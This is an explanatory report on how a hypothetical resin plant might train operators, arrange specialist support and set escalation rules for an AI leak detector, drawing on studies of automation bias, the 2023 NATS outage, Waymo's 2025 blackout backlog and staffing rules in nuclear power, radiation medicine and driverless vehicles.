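Explanations seem to make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions more accurately with a language model (82.6 percent) than without one (70.8 percent). When the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt correct advice (77 percent of the time, up from 34), but physicians were also much less likely to resist incorrect advice (35 percent of the time, down from 92). The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and some may have judged generously because they already agreed with it, but the fall in resistance is still too large to ignore.

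A technical explanation may also make no sense to the people who use the system, as Vatn and Myklebust (2026) point out in *Human factors in the age of AI*. And people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to check may make them defer more.

Information from outside the model looks more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different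 families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the improvement may not be due to the traffic light alone.

The resin plant has physical gas detectors, which provide a better check on the AI than a second opinion from similar software. The plant should display their readings next to the AI's verdict and teach operators to treat any explanation as part of the AI's advice, which they still have to check against those readings.

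### Watching a reliable machine

Perhaps no training can make people good at watching a machine that almost never fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency, or too little monitoring of automation, in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, as they do in most control rooms.

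The students in the 2008 experiment are a partial counterexample. In the minutes before a fault, those who had experienced misses in training looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned. But the students faced 14 faults in 100 minutes. An operator in automatic mode may go for years without a leak that the AI misses, and every check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile.

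The objection is largely right about vigilance, but it does not apply to diagnosis and takeover, which begin after something has caught the operator's attention and improve with practice. This distinction also helps explain why Manzey concluded in 2010 that training does not prevent automation bias, but reported two years later that experiencing a failure cut one form of it by more than three quarters. The later experiment tested how people dealt with a diagnosis already in front of them, and even then a few still followed it.

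The resin plant should therefore rely as much as possible on equipment and routine checks to detect problems, such as separate gas detectors, an alarm for a blocked camera and regular rounds with a handheld detector. It can also give operators fewer competing tasks while they are monitoring. If the safety case still depends on somebody spotting a leak that no instrument has registered, more training will not make that realistic. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

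### A programme for the resin plant

Each of the 20 operators would complete the hours below for each mode before the plant switches to it. The hours are estimates for an invented plant and do not come from a trial. The failure drills need not take long, since Bahner and colleagues fitted theirs into three 20-minute units.

| Before this mode | Training | Hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | General course on AI, limited to what operators need | 2 | Gives operators a reason to check, and supports AI literacy under EU law |
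| Advice | Judge recordings of past alarms, then see the AI's verdict and the true cause | 5 | Shows this AI's typical errors and what its confidence figure means |
| Advice | Simulated shifts in which the AI misses a leak, raises a false alarm or names the wrong section | 4 | Practice with one kind of failure may not protect against another |
| Advice | Close the valves by hand against the clock | 3 | Provides baseline figures while operators are still in practice |
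| Advice | Walk round the site with the list of conditions the supplier tested | 2 | Shows what could take the AI outside its operating domain |
| Veto | Team exercise on who does what in each mode | 2 | Stops operators from waiting for the AI to do their task |
| Veto | Forty 60-second decisions, some with a wrong isolation or a wrong dismissal | 4 | Leaves operators with a method they can use at once |
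| Veto | Switch the AI back to advice mode, or off | 2 | The AI's mistakes now take effect unless somebody stops them |
| Veto | Work through cases without the AI, from first reading to closed valve | 4 | Operators rarely do this on shift any more |
| Automatic | Hard referred cases that arrive without notice during a simulated shift | 8 | Each operator gets only one real case every two years |
| Automatic | Finish isolations that stopped halfway | 4 | The task is new, so nobody has experience of it |
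| Automatic | Find out why the AI isolated a section, and decide whether to restart | 4 | The operator did not make the decision to close the valves |
| Automatic | Respond when a separate detector contradicts the AI, and take the AI out of service | 4 | The AI may give no sign that it is wrong |

That makes 16 hours before advice mode, 12 before veto mode and 20 before automatic mode, or 48 hours per operator and 960 for all 20 operators. A recruit who joins when the plant is already in automatic mode needs all 48 hours, plus enough supervised manual work to learn what the others knew before the plant introduced the AI.

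If the budget is too small, the plant should shorten the general course before cutting the failure drills or the manual cases. If the plant chooses the redesign in which the AI isolates a section whenever its confidence is low, it can drop the eight hours on referred cases and spend some of that time on restarts.

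## Which specialist operators need, for what and how quickly

After 48 hours of training, an operator at the resin plant should be able to judge most suspected leaks and take a faulty AI out of service, but still can't tell whether last week's software update made the AI worse at finding small leaks. That takes knowledge of how the model works, so the plant needs expert support.

Before deciding whom to hire, it helps to list the questions operators cannot answer, because these determine which specialist the plant needs and how soon. The plant can compile this list with little effort by having operators spend two months in advice mode writing down everything they needed to know about the AI or the plant's protections and could not find out during the shift.

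### Which questions go to whom

Questions about the model go to an AI specialist:

- *Is this output outside the operating domain?* Suppose scaffolding hides part of a camera's view. The specialist can mask the same part of the picture in recordings of past leaks and count how many the AI still finds.
- *Have the data drifted?* The specialist compares this month's sensor readings with the training data. The IET advises looking for the cause as well, because an attacker may be feeding the model biased data to influence its decisions. The plant would then need a security specialist too.
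- *Did the update change the AI's behaviour?* The specialist runs the old and new versions on the same recordings and lists every case in which they differ.

Questions about the plant's protections go to a functional safety specialist:

- *May we continue with this function degraded?* That depends on which accidents the function prevents and how well the other protections cover them.
- *What replaces it?* A patrol with a handheld detector every half hour might be enough for a slow leak, but not for a burst pipe.
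- *Does the safety argument still hold?* The specialist looks for an assumption that is no longer true, for example that the AI detects a small leak within two minutes.

Some questions need both specialists. Suppose an update cuts false alarms by a third but misses two of 50 recorded leaks that the old version found. The AI specialist can discover the missed leaks but cannot say how much they matter. If both were beside a fixed gas detector, the conventional trip would soon have acted. If they were at the far end of a pipe, nothing else would have caught them. The functional safety specialist knows where the detectors are and can judge this, but alone might have accepted the supplier's claim that the update improves accuracy.

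The IET warns that AI and functional safety specialists rarely know each other's field, so the plant should not rely on them to ask each other the right questions. A one-page form can help. The AI specialist fills in how often the model is wrong, under what conditions, in which direction, and whether the operator's screen would show the error. The functional safety specialist fills in how large an error the safety argument can tolerate, and for how long. The plant will use the form often, because the IET wants an impact assessment and fresh assurance after any change in operation, including retraining the model to correct for drift.

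### How quickly the answer has to come

For each question on the list, the plant can work through four points.

1. *How long is it before somebody could be hurt?* From this time the plant subtracts what it takes to notice the problem, explain it, work out an answer and act on it. The remainder is the longest that an operator can wait for a specialist.
2. *Can the plant hold a safe state in the meantime?* If so, the plant should find out how long the state lasts and what it costs. The resin plant can stop the feed and cool the batch, but after perhaps eight hours the resin starts to set in the pipes.
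3. *How often does the question arise?* If operators ask every week whether a camera lens is too dirty, a specialist should answer once and turn the answer into a procedure.
4. *Who may stop the process, and who may restart it?* A specialist's answer is useless if nobody on shift has the authority to act on it.

Suppose thick fog covers the site and the AI starts to flag leaks all along one pipe. The plant switches to advice mode and sends people out with handheld detectors. It can spare these people for 90 minutes. The operator takes 10 minutes to realise that the fog may be the cause. A call to an AI specialist takes 40 minutes, and acting on the answer takes another 10. The operator can therefore wait up to 30 minutes for a specialist to become free.

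A failure in British air traffic control shows how far the real time can exceed the planned one. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system with which the air traffic control company NATS processes flight plans shut itself down. The system was conventional software, not AI. According to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an independent panel wrote for Britain's aviation regulator, NATS had four levels of support:

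- engineers on site at all times, each of whom covered 50 to 60 systems;
- system experts, each of whom covered about five systems, on site on working days and otherwise on call within an hour;
- design experts, available on request but not on a rota;
- the manufacturer.

The engineers on site could not fix the fault. The system expert on call first tried to fix it remotely, then took an hour and a half to arrive for a full restart, which nobody could do remotely. NATS asked the design expert for help only after more than three hours, and the manufacturer only after more than four. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

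NATS lost much of the four hours by trying each level of support before it called the next. An earlier call would not have saved all of that time, because the engineers had already ruled out several causes. The resin plant can avoid this delay by setting a time limit for escalation. For example, if the operator and the first specialist have not solved the problem in 20 minutes, they call the supplier, even if they still have ideas to try.

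NATS could wait because it had a safe state. Its controllers had four hours of stored flight data, although NATS thought it would have to restrict flights after about two, when too many flight plans would have changed for staff to update by hand. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Such an expensive safe state puts pressure on people to restart early, so the plant should decide who can authorise a restart before it needs one.

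### Authority to stop and restart

At NATS, no single person was accountable for managing the incident. The design experts, who knew the system best, were not allowed to change it while it was operating. The system expert also had trouble with a password that colleagues could not readily verify. The resin plant should therefore test a specialist's access, as well as the phone number, before relying on either.

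Gaube and colleagues give an example of how to divide authority in a hospital. A radiologist can override the AI's reading of one scan. The clinical lead can suspend the AI for a whole type of case, and then informs the technical team and the vendor. Applying their framework to hiring, they found that two overseers without clear roles could each leave the job to the other.

At the resin plant, any operator should be able to switch the AI back to advice mode without asking anyone. The same applies to isolating a section, provided that is safe at that stage of the batch. A restart can wait, so the rules for it can be stricter. The shift manager authorises a restart if the cause is clear and nothing has changed. If the cause is unknown, or if somebody has changed the model or a sensor, the functional safety specialist has to agree first. The AI specialist only supplies evidence for that decision.

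### Five arrangements

Rules fix some of these arrangements in nuclear power, radiation medicine and driverless vehicles, but most plants have to choose for themselves.

| Arrangement | Suits questions that | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator trained to specialist level | Need an answer within minutes, on any shift | Months of study for at least one person per team | The knowledge goes out of date, and in an emergency the person has to operate and advise at once |
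| Specialist on shift | Arise often, need an answer within minutes and cannot go into a procedure | About five people for each round-the-clock post | The specialist has too little to do and loses practice |
| Specialist on call | Are rare and can wait an hour or more | Standby pay and secure remote access | The specialist arrives late and does not know what has happened |
| Shared remote desk | Arise at many similar sites and can wait about half an hour | A share of the desk's staff | All the sites call at once |
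| Periodic review | Concern slow changes that show only in totals | A few days of specialist time each quarter | The problem starts the day after the review |

Of the five kinds of specialist, only an operator trained to specialist level is sure to know both the model and what the plant is doing today. If the plant has five shift teams and trains one operator on each for 400 hours, the training takes 2,000 hours, about twice the 960 hours that its whole programme takes for all 20 operators. The plant would also have to repeat much of the training. Osborne and Nicholson cite research that puts the half-life of technical skills at about two and a half years, compared with about five for skills in general. Training operators to this level makes most sense at a remote site with unreliable communications.

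NATS's figures give a rough idea of what a specialist on shift would cost. It estimated that keeping system experts on site at all times at its two centres would take 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year, or about £113,000 to £166,000 per person. Filling one post round the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or just over five people if each works 1,700 hours. At NATS's rates, that would cost the resin plant about £580,000 to £850,000 a year. Having both kinds of specialist would double the cost and give the plant one specialist for every two operators.

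NATS also doubted that the extra experts could maintain their expertise. Its current experts learn by working on system projects, and people who mostly waited for faults would not get that experience. The CAA panel accepted that permanent cover might not be worth the money, but saw a case for cover in the busy summer months. The resin plant could similarly have an AI specialist on shift only for the first four weeks after it moves to a more autonomous mode.

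Periodic review is cheap and finds problems that nobody on shift could see. A model that goes from missing one leak in 50 to missing three may look normal to every operator, because each sees so few cases. But with quarterly reviews, drift that begins just after a review can continue for three months, during which the AI at the resin plant would flag about 60 suspected leaks. A nightly automatic comparison of sensor readings with the training data would shorten the delay, provided somebody reads the result.

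For the resin plant, the choices might look like this.

| Question | Who answers | How soon | In the meantime | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the AI about to dismiss a real leak? | Operator | 60 seconds | No time to wait | Operator training |
| Has the fog taken the AI outside its operating domain? | AI specialist | 90 minutes, including the call | Advice mode and handheld detectors | Shared desk |
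| A camera has failed. May we start the next batch? | Functional safety specialist | A few hours | Do not start | On call |
| The AI closed the valves and nobody can find out why. May we restart? | Both | Before the resin sets | Keep the section isolated and the batch cool | On call, with the shared desk |
| Does the update make the AI miss more leaks? | Both | Before installation | Keep the old version | Review before each update |
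| Have the data drifted? | AI specialist | Weeks | Nightly automatic comparison | Quarterly review |

None of these questions needs a permanent specialist on shift, mainly because the plant can nearly always hold a safe state. In a plant that could not, several of the questions would move to the top row, and operators would have to answer them alone. If the operators could not do so reliably, the plant should not adopt the higher level of autonomy.

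### How many people a shared desk needs

Suppose 12 sites share a desk of AI specialists, and each site calls about once a day. The desk then gets one call every two hours on average, and the average call takes 40 minutes. One specialist would be busy for only a third of the time, but calls come at random, so some would arrive while the specialist is talking to another site.

Queueing theory can estimate how long those callers wait. The main tool is the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait at all. D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, defines its key quantity, the offered load, as the rate at which calls arrive divided by the rate at which one person can deal with them. Here calls arrive at λ = 0.5 an hour and one specialist can handle μ = 1.5 an hour, so the offered load is a = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3. For n specialists,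 the probability of waiting is

C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + B), where B = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

Two more formulas follow from it:

average wait = C / (nμ − λ)

probability of waiting longer than t = C × e^(−(nμ − λ)t)

With one specialist, C is 1/3. The average wait is (1/3) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The probability of waiting more than half an hour is 1/3 × e^(−0.5), or about 20 percent. The operator in the fog example could wait half an hour at most, so about one call in five would be answered too late.

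With two specialists, B is 0.067 and C is 0.067 / (1 + 0.333 + 0.067) = 0.048. The average wait falls to 0.048 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.019 hours, or about one minute, and 1.4 percent of callers wait more than half an hour. About 60 calls a year across the 12 sites would wait that long, so each site needs a plan for a call that nobody answers in time. At NATS's rates, two round-the-clock posts would cost each site about £100,000 to £140,000 a year.

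Larger desks need a smaller reserve of staff relative to their load. D'Auria gives the usual rule, which is to have enough people for the offered load plus a reserve that grows with the square root of that load. A desk with four times as many calls therefore needs only about twice the reserve.

The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at a steady average rate. In real call centres, the rate is often not steady. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) notes that the rate in the peak hour can be much higher than the daily average. If all 12 of the desk's daily calls came within the same eight hours, one specialist would have no spare time and the queue would tend to lengthen throughout the shift. With two specialists, callers would wait 13 minutes on average, and about 16 percent would wait more than half an hour. The desk should therefore do the calculation for its busiest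 hours.

### When every site calls at once

A faulty update breaks the other assumption, that calls are independent. Suppose the supplier installs one at all 12 sites overnight, and in the morning every AI starts to flag leaks that do not exist. Twelve calls arrive within a few minutes. If each takes exactly 40 minutes, the two specialists answer two sites immediately, two more after 40 minutes, and the last two after 3 hours and 20 minutes. Ten of the 12 sites wait longer than half an hour, although the formula gave a figure of 1.4 percent. With a third specialist, the longest wait would still be two hours.

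Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modelled such surges for centres that help driverless cars remotely. In the scheme they studied, a car in difficulty sends its current state to the centre, a simulation generates several possible futures from it, and different people judge them, so each request arrives as a batch of tasks. When they increased batch size and staffing together, the sudden jumps in workload did not average out. The economy of scale in D'Auria's rule therefore disappears for calls with a common cause, so four times as many sites need about four times the reserve. Daw and colleagues still found remote support far more efficient than a safety driver in every car, so surges are not a reason to abandon shared desks.

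San Francisco had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog. After a public hearing, the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that more than 1,500 vehicles had stalled. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and one ambulance was held up for 40 minutes. City officials also complained that Waymo in one case took almost an hour to respond to them.

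The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each request was reasonable on its own. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the taxis were blocking others, so helping one might first require moving another. It suggests that this is hard for a support system that treats each vehicle separately.

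The resin plant's desk has an advantage in a surge because the calls share a cause and probably an answer. After two or three similar calls, the specialists should stop answering sites one by one and send all 12 the same instruction, such as to go back to the previous version. This only works if somebody notices the pattern and the desk can reach every control room at once. Waymo told the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

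The supplier can also install each update at one site first and wait a week before updating the others. This will reveal a large rise in false alarms, but not a small rise in missed leaks, because a plant like this one has only four or five suspected leaks a week. The AI specialist should therefore run the new version on old recordings too. Neither step helps with a cold spell or a power cut, which can affect every site in a region on the same day. Each site must be able to hold a safe state for longer than the longest wait in a surge, in this case 3 hours and 20 minutes. The resin plant can wait only 30 minutes for help with the fog question. If it cannot reach the desk in that time, it should stop the feed and cool the batch.

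### Can an AI assistant be the specialist?

An AI assistant that answers questions in ordinary language can reply within seconds, even at three in the morning, and to all 12 sites at once. It might also search the safety case, the maintenance records and the supplier's notes faster than any specialist.

There is little direct evidence on assistants that support control-room operators. The closest work is on AI that helps engineers look for hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several tests. In one, specialists had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. In another, only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios that four language models produced for a standard hazard study were valid. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to what an assistant can do today.

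Siddique's own argument is about the order of work. In his model, an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the safety issues and the AI alone finds 65 percent. If the AI drafts the analysis and the engineer reviews it, the draft narrows what the engineer looks for, most of the effort goes into checking what is already there, and the engineer doubts any finding that the AI did not make. Siddique assumes that these effects leave 80, 30 and 70 percent of the engineer's ability to find new issues, or 16.8 percent when multiplied together. In the model, managers then cut the time by 40 percent because the AI is fast. The engineer now finds only about 9 percent of the issues that the AI missed. Together they find 68 percent of all issues, well below the 85 percent that the engineer would have found alone.

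| Who does what | Share of issues found in the model |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| Engineer analyses, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineer analyses first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are illustrative, not measured, and the ranking depends on them. Siddique's formula implies that letting the AI draft first does no harm once the AI alone finds about 84 percent of the issues (the paper gives 74, which does not match the formula). If the AI alone found 95 percent, letting it draft first would catch about 95 percent of the issues, while having the engineer go first would catch about 92. The advice to let people think first is therefore sound for a mediocre assistant but may be wrong for an excellent one. A plant can't easily tell which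 it has, because nobody has a complete list of the plant's hazards to score the assistant against.

In the row with three engineers, nearly all of the missing 12 percent comes from blind spots that Siddique assumes the people and the AI share, so more reviewers would not find those issues.

Shared blind spots are also the main danger when one AI advises on another. Suppose the leak detector and the assistant each misjudge 10 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the general case, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

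both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, almost four times what the plant might expect. Each time this happened, the assistant would confirm the detector's mistake.

A correlation of that size is realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether fixed statements were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. When the two came from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. Better models may not help either, because Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that the errors of more accurate models coincided more. On one set of tests, when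 two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge.

None of these studies involved leaks, and a detector that works from cameras and microphones has less in common with a language model than two language models have with each other. But, as with an alarm that shares the AI's sensor, the plant can easily cause the detector and the language model to make the same error by giving them the same inputs, such as readings from one drifting gas sensor or the same supplier's description of the operating domain. NATS's backup had its own power supply and room, but it ran the same software on the same flight plan, so it shut down for the same reason as the main system. The whole failure took about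 20 seconds.

An assistant is most useful where operators can check its answer quickly. It can find the page of the safety case that covers a failed camera, list what changed in the last update, or prepare a summary so that the specialist does not spend the first ten minutes of a call catching up. For questions of judgement, operators can give the assistant a statement and its opposite in separate conversations, for example that the AI is inside its operating domain and that it is outside. If the assistant agrees with both, it is wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test based on this idea, though it cannot catch an assistant that gives consistent but wrong answers.

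The plant should also treat advice to stop differently from advice to continue. If the assistant recommends going back to advice mode or holding the batch, an operator can usually follow it at little risk, and if the advice is wrong, some production is lost. If it recommends continuing with a degraded function or restarting, a mistake could hurt someone, and during a surge all 12 sites might receive the same wrong answer within a minute. The functional safety specialist should therefore decide whether to allow the plant to continue or restart, using evidence that neither the assistant nor the detector produced.

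## How nuclear power, radiation medicine and driverless vehicles set expert support

The resin plant can decide for itself how much expert support to give its operators. Nuclear plants, hospitals that use radiation and German operators of driverless vehicles have less choice, because regulators or lawmakers have made part of that decision for them. American robotaxi companies do much the same work as the German operators under far fewer rules, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the rules add.

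### Nuclear power: an engineer within ten minutes

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and the reactor began losing cooling water. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the control system had sent the command. Another instrument seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. The leak went on for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had a second valve closed. By then the core was badly damaged.

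Nobody on shift was assigned to work out what could explain all the readings together, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had never required anyone to be. According to NRC guidance for newer reactors, the rules before the accident required only an operator at the controls and a licensed senior operator at the plant or on call.

The NRC responded with the shift technical advisor, a role it set out in 1980 in item I.A.1.1 of NUREG-0737. The advisor needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent in science or engineering, and training in how the plant behaves during faults and accidents. Advisors had to reach the control room within ten minutes of a call, which in practice meant staying on site. They could sleep there and be on duty for longer than one shift.

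The advisor's job was to assess accidents as they happened and to study what had gone wrong in the past at this plant and others. The NRC preferred the same people to do both. Doing both also keeps advisors in practice between emergencies. NATS doubted it could keep experts in practice if they mostly waited for faults. The NRC also wanted advisors to have no commercial duties, so that pressure to keep producing electricity would not affect their judgement.

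The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Technical Advisor* (1980) describes the post as an interim position. Within three to five years, shift supervisors were to have an engineering degree or equivalent qualifications themselves, so crews would no longer need a separate advisor for that knowledge.

That did not happen on schedule. Instead, the NRC issued a policy statement in October 1985 that gave plants two options. NRC's *Degree and Experience Requirement* summarises them: a plant could keep a separate advisor on each shift, or it could merge the post with a senior operator's if that person had a suitable technical degree or a professional engineer's licence. The NRC then encouraged plants to merge the posts. It also considered requiring degrees more widely among senior operators, but in 1989 it decided only to encourage them.

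A merged post is attractive because the person already knows the state of the plant, holds a licence and has the crew's trust, and because the company pays one salary instead of two. The main objection came from the NRC's own panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984). In its reply, the NRC (1984) summarised the committee's concern as the loss of the advisor's independent, "diverse" perspective. A senior operator in an emergency is busy running the plant and will tend to share the crew's existing explanation. Three Mile Island gives the committee some support, because the supervisor who dealt with the valve had not spent the previous two hours reasoning with the others. One accident is weak evidence for a staffing rule, though, and a newcomer can waste time on things the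 crew has already ruled out.

Separate advisors were not always as available as the rule intended either. NRC's *Issue 175* describes a 1993 staff review, which found that the advisor was only on call at 20 of 79 sites with dedicated advisors, and that some advisors had other emergency duties. Those duties may make an advisor unavailable when the crew needs one. For example, an advisor who has to help fight a fire cannot also work out how the fire is affecting the reactor.

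Such reviews show how plants staffed the advisor post, but they are much weaker evidence of its value. Judging that would require knowing how often an advisor noticed something the crew had missed.

The NRC is more cautious about setting fixed staffing numbers for newer reactor designs. It acknowledges that the control-room staffing levels it wrote for large water-cooled reactors could require too many or too few operators at other reactors, depending on the design, how the plant runs and the operators' workload. A rule based on one accident at one type of plant can be sensible for that type but unsuitable for others.

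### Radiation medicine: more expertise where the dose is higher

A 2013 EU directive on radiation safety, 2013/59/Euratom, requires hospitals to involve a medical physics expert, who understands how radiation behaves in equipment and in patients. A national authority must recognise the expert's competence. European Commission guidelines set the expected qualification at level 8 of the European Qualifications Framework, the highest level and equivalent to a doctorate.

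Article 58 of the directive matches the expert's involvement to the radiation risk:

- In radiotherapy, the expert must be closely involved. Standardised treatments with radioactive medicines are an exception.
- In those standardised treatments, and in high-dose imaging and image-guided procedures, the expert must be involved.
- In other uses, such as ordinary X-rays, the expert is involved as appropriate, for consultation and advice.

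The directive does not set a response time in minutes. Much of the expert's work comes before anyone treats a patient, such as helping to specify equipment, testing it before first use, planning quality checks and training staff. The expert also helps to analyse accidental exposures. This arrangement suits radiotherapy, where a hospital often spreads the dose over several weeks and a wrong setting could harm every patient treated until somebody finds it. A specialist who arrived within ten minutes would usually be too late for the first patient, and protecting later patients would not usually require such a fast response.

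The directive does not mention AI, so how closely the expert must be involved with an AI tool depends on the procedure it is used for. For example, software that outlines a patient's organs on a scan, to show treatment planners where the beam must not go, is part of radiotherapy, which requires the expert's close involvement. Before the hospital uses the software, the expert might run it on scans of 30 earlier patients whose organs doctors outlined by hand, and calculate how the differences between the outlines would have changed the dose. An error of three millimetres may hardly matter at the edge of a lung but could be serious beside the spinal cord. After an update, the expert can repeat the comparison on the same scans.

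An AI that sharpens low-dose CT scans would usually need the expert too, to check that small tumours are still visible. For an AI that reads ordinary chest X-rays, a hospital could comply by asking the expert for advice when it saw a reason to.

That last case shows that the scale works for radiation hazards but takes almost no account of the hazard that the AI adds. If the AI clears normal chest X-rays by itself and no radiologist looks at them, the main danger is a missed tumour, but the directive requires little of the physicist because the radiation dose is tiny. The level of expert support also does not rise with autonomy. In radiotherapy, software that suggests an outline and software that applies it automatically get the same level. One advantage is that a hospital cannot avoid expert scrutiny by calling a tool "advisory".

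The directive's definition allows the medical physics "expert" to be a group of people, where national law permits. The resin plant could likewise make its AI specialist and its functional safety specialist jointly responsible for giving one recognised answer.

### Germany: a qualified supervisor for every driverless vehicle

German law allows vehicles to drive without a driver in approved areas, on condition that a person called the technical supervisor stands behind them. The requirements are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance of the federal transport ministry known as the AFGBV. Under section 14, the supervisor needs:

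- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, vehicle, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering;
- training by the manufacturer on the vehicle in question;
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle;
- a record that shows the person is reliable, which rules out anyone with more than three penalty points.

The supervisor can switch off the autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres, for example when the vehicle needs to cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The company has to prove that somebody can do both at any time, anywhere in the approved area. It must also report staff changes to the authority immediately, and it loses its permit if it no longer meets the staffing conditions.

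Supervisors may use assistants, who do not need a degree but must have at least three years' experience in transport or with motor vehicles. The manufacturer must train assistants at least once a year on the vehicle and any significant changes to it. The training ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated malfunctions. By contrast, none of the laws and standards that apply to the resin plant requires operators to prove every year that they can handle a failure.

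Section 14's rule on restarting may be its most useful part for other industries. If a driverless bus, for example, detects a problem and stops at the roadside, the supervisor has to investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result, before the bus may continue. If a defect caused the stop, a person has to drive the bus until the defect is permanently fixed. If the stopped bus endangers traffic, the company must remove it at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data.

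#### Is the degree necessary?

The argument against the degree requirement is that much of the work needs judgement about traffic, which an engineering course does not teach. The list of subjects also seems odd for an AI-driven vehicle because it omits computer science. An aircraft engineer with no experience of neural networks would qualify after the manufacturer's training, but a machine learning graduate would not.

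Companies also complain about the cost and difficulty of the German rules as a whole. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, argues in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from trials to regular service has stalled and that the rules should become more practical and cheaper to apply. Kellerhoff (2026), in *9 Jahre Testmodus*, reports that Germany has been testing self-driving buses for nine years and that two former showcase projects have closed. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wants larger model regions to speed things up. The degree requirement is at most part of the cause, since a company also needs approval for the vehicle and for each operating area.

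The degree requirement is probably less expensive than it looks. Section 14 sets no limit on the number of vehicles or assistants per supervisor, so one engineer could support a whole shift of assistants. Lawmakers amended the ordinance in May 2026 but kept the requirement.

### American robotaxis: advice from a shared pool

In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves who may help a driverless vehicle. No federal standard covers these workers, although California has training requirements. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry, asked seven companies about their remote assistants in February 2026 and called for federal oversight in March.

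The companies describe much the same basic arrangement in their replies, but differ in what assistants may do and how the company prepares them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the truck company's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. The truck asks for help, the assistant offers information or a suggestion, and the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

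| Company | What assistants may do | Qualifications and training |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise only | US licence and five years' driving history; coursework, shadowing and supervised practice |
| May Mobility | Suggest a choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | US licence and experience of remote operations, preferably a related degree; simulation, then supervised work with live vehicles |
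| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US licence and clean driving record |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | US licence for at least three years; classroom, driving and simulated cases |
| Waymo | Advise; a special team can also move a stopped car at 2 mph | Local licence and five years' clean record; a certificate for each type of request |
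| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Driving licence, background check and company training |

None of the staff in the table need an engineering degree. In some respects, though, the companies go further than the German rules. Waymo says in its reply that it retrains and recertifies all its agents every six months, twice as often as the AFGBV requires for assistants. An agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent is certified to use, and an agent who makes a mistake loses the certificate until they have had more training. A senior team in the United States handles the most difficult events, such as collisions. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme against an industry code of practice.

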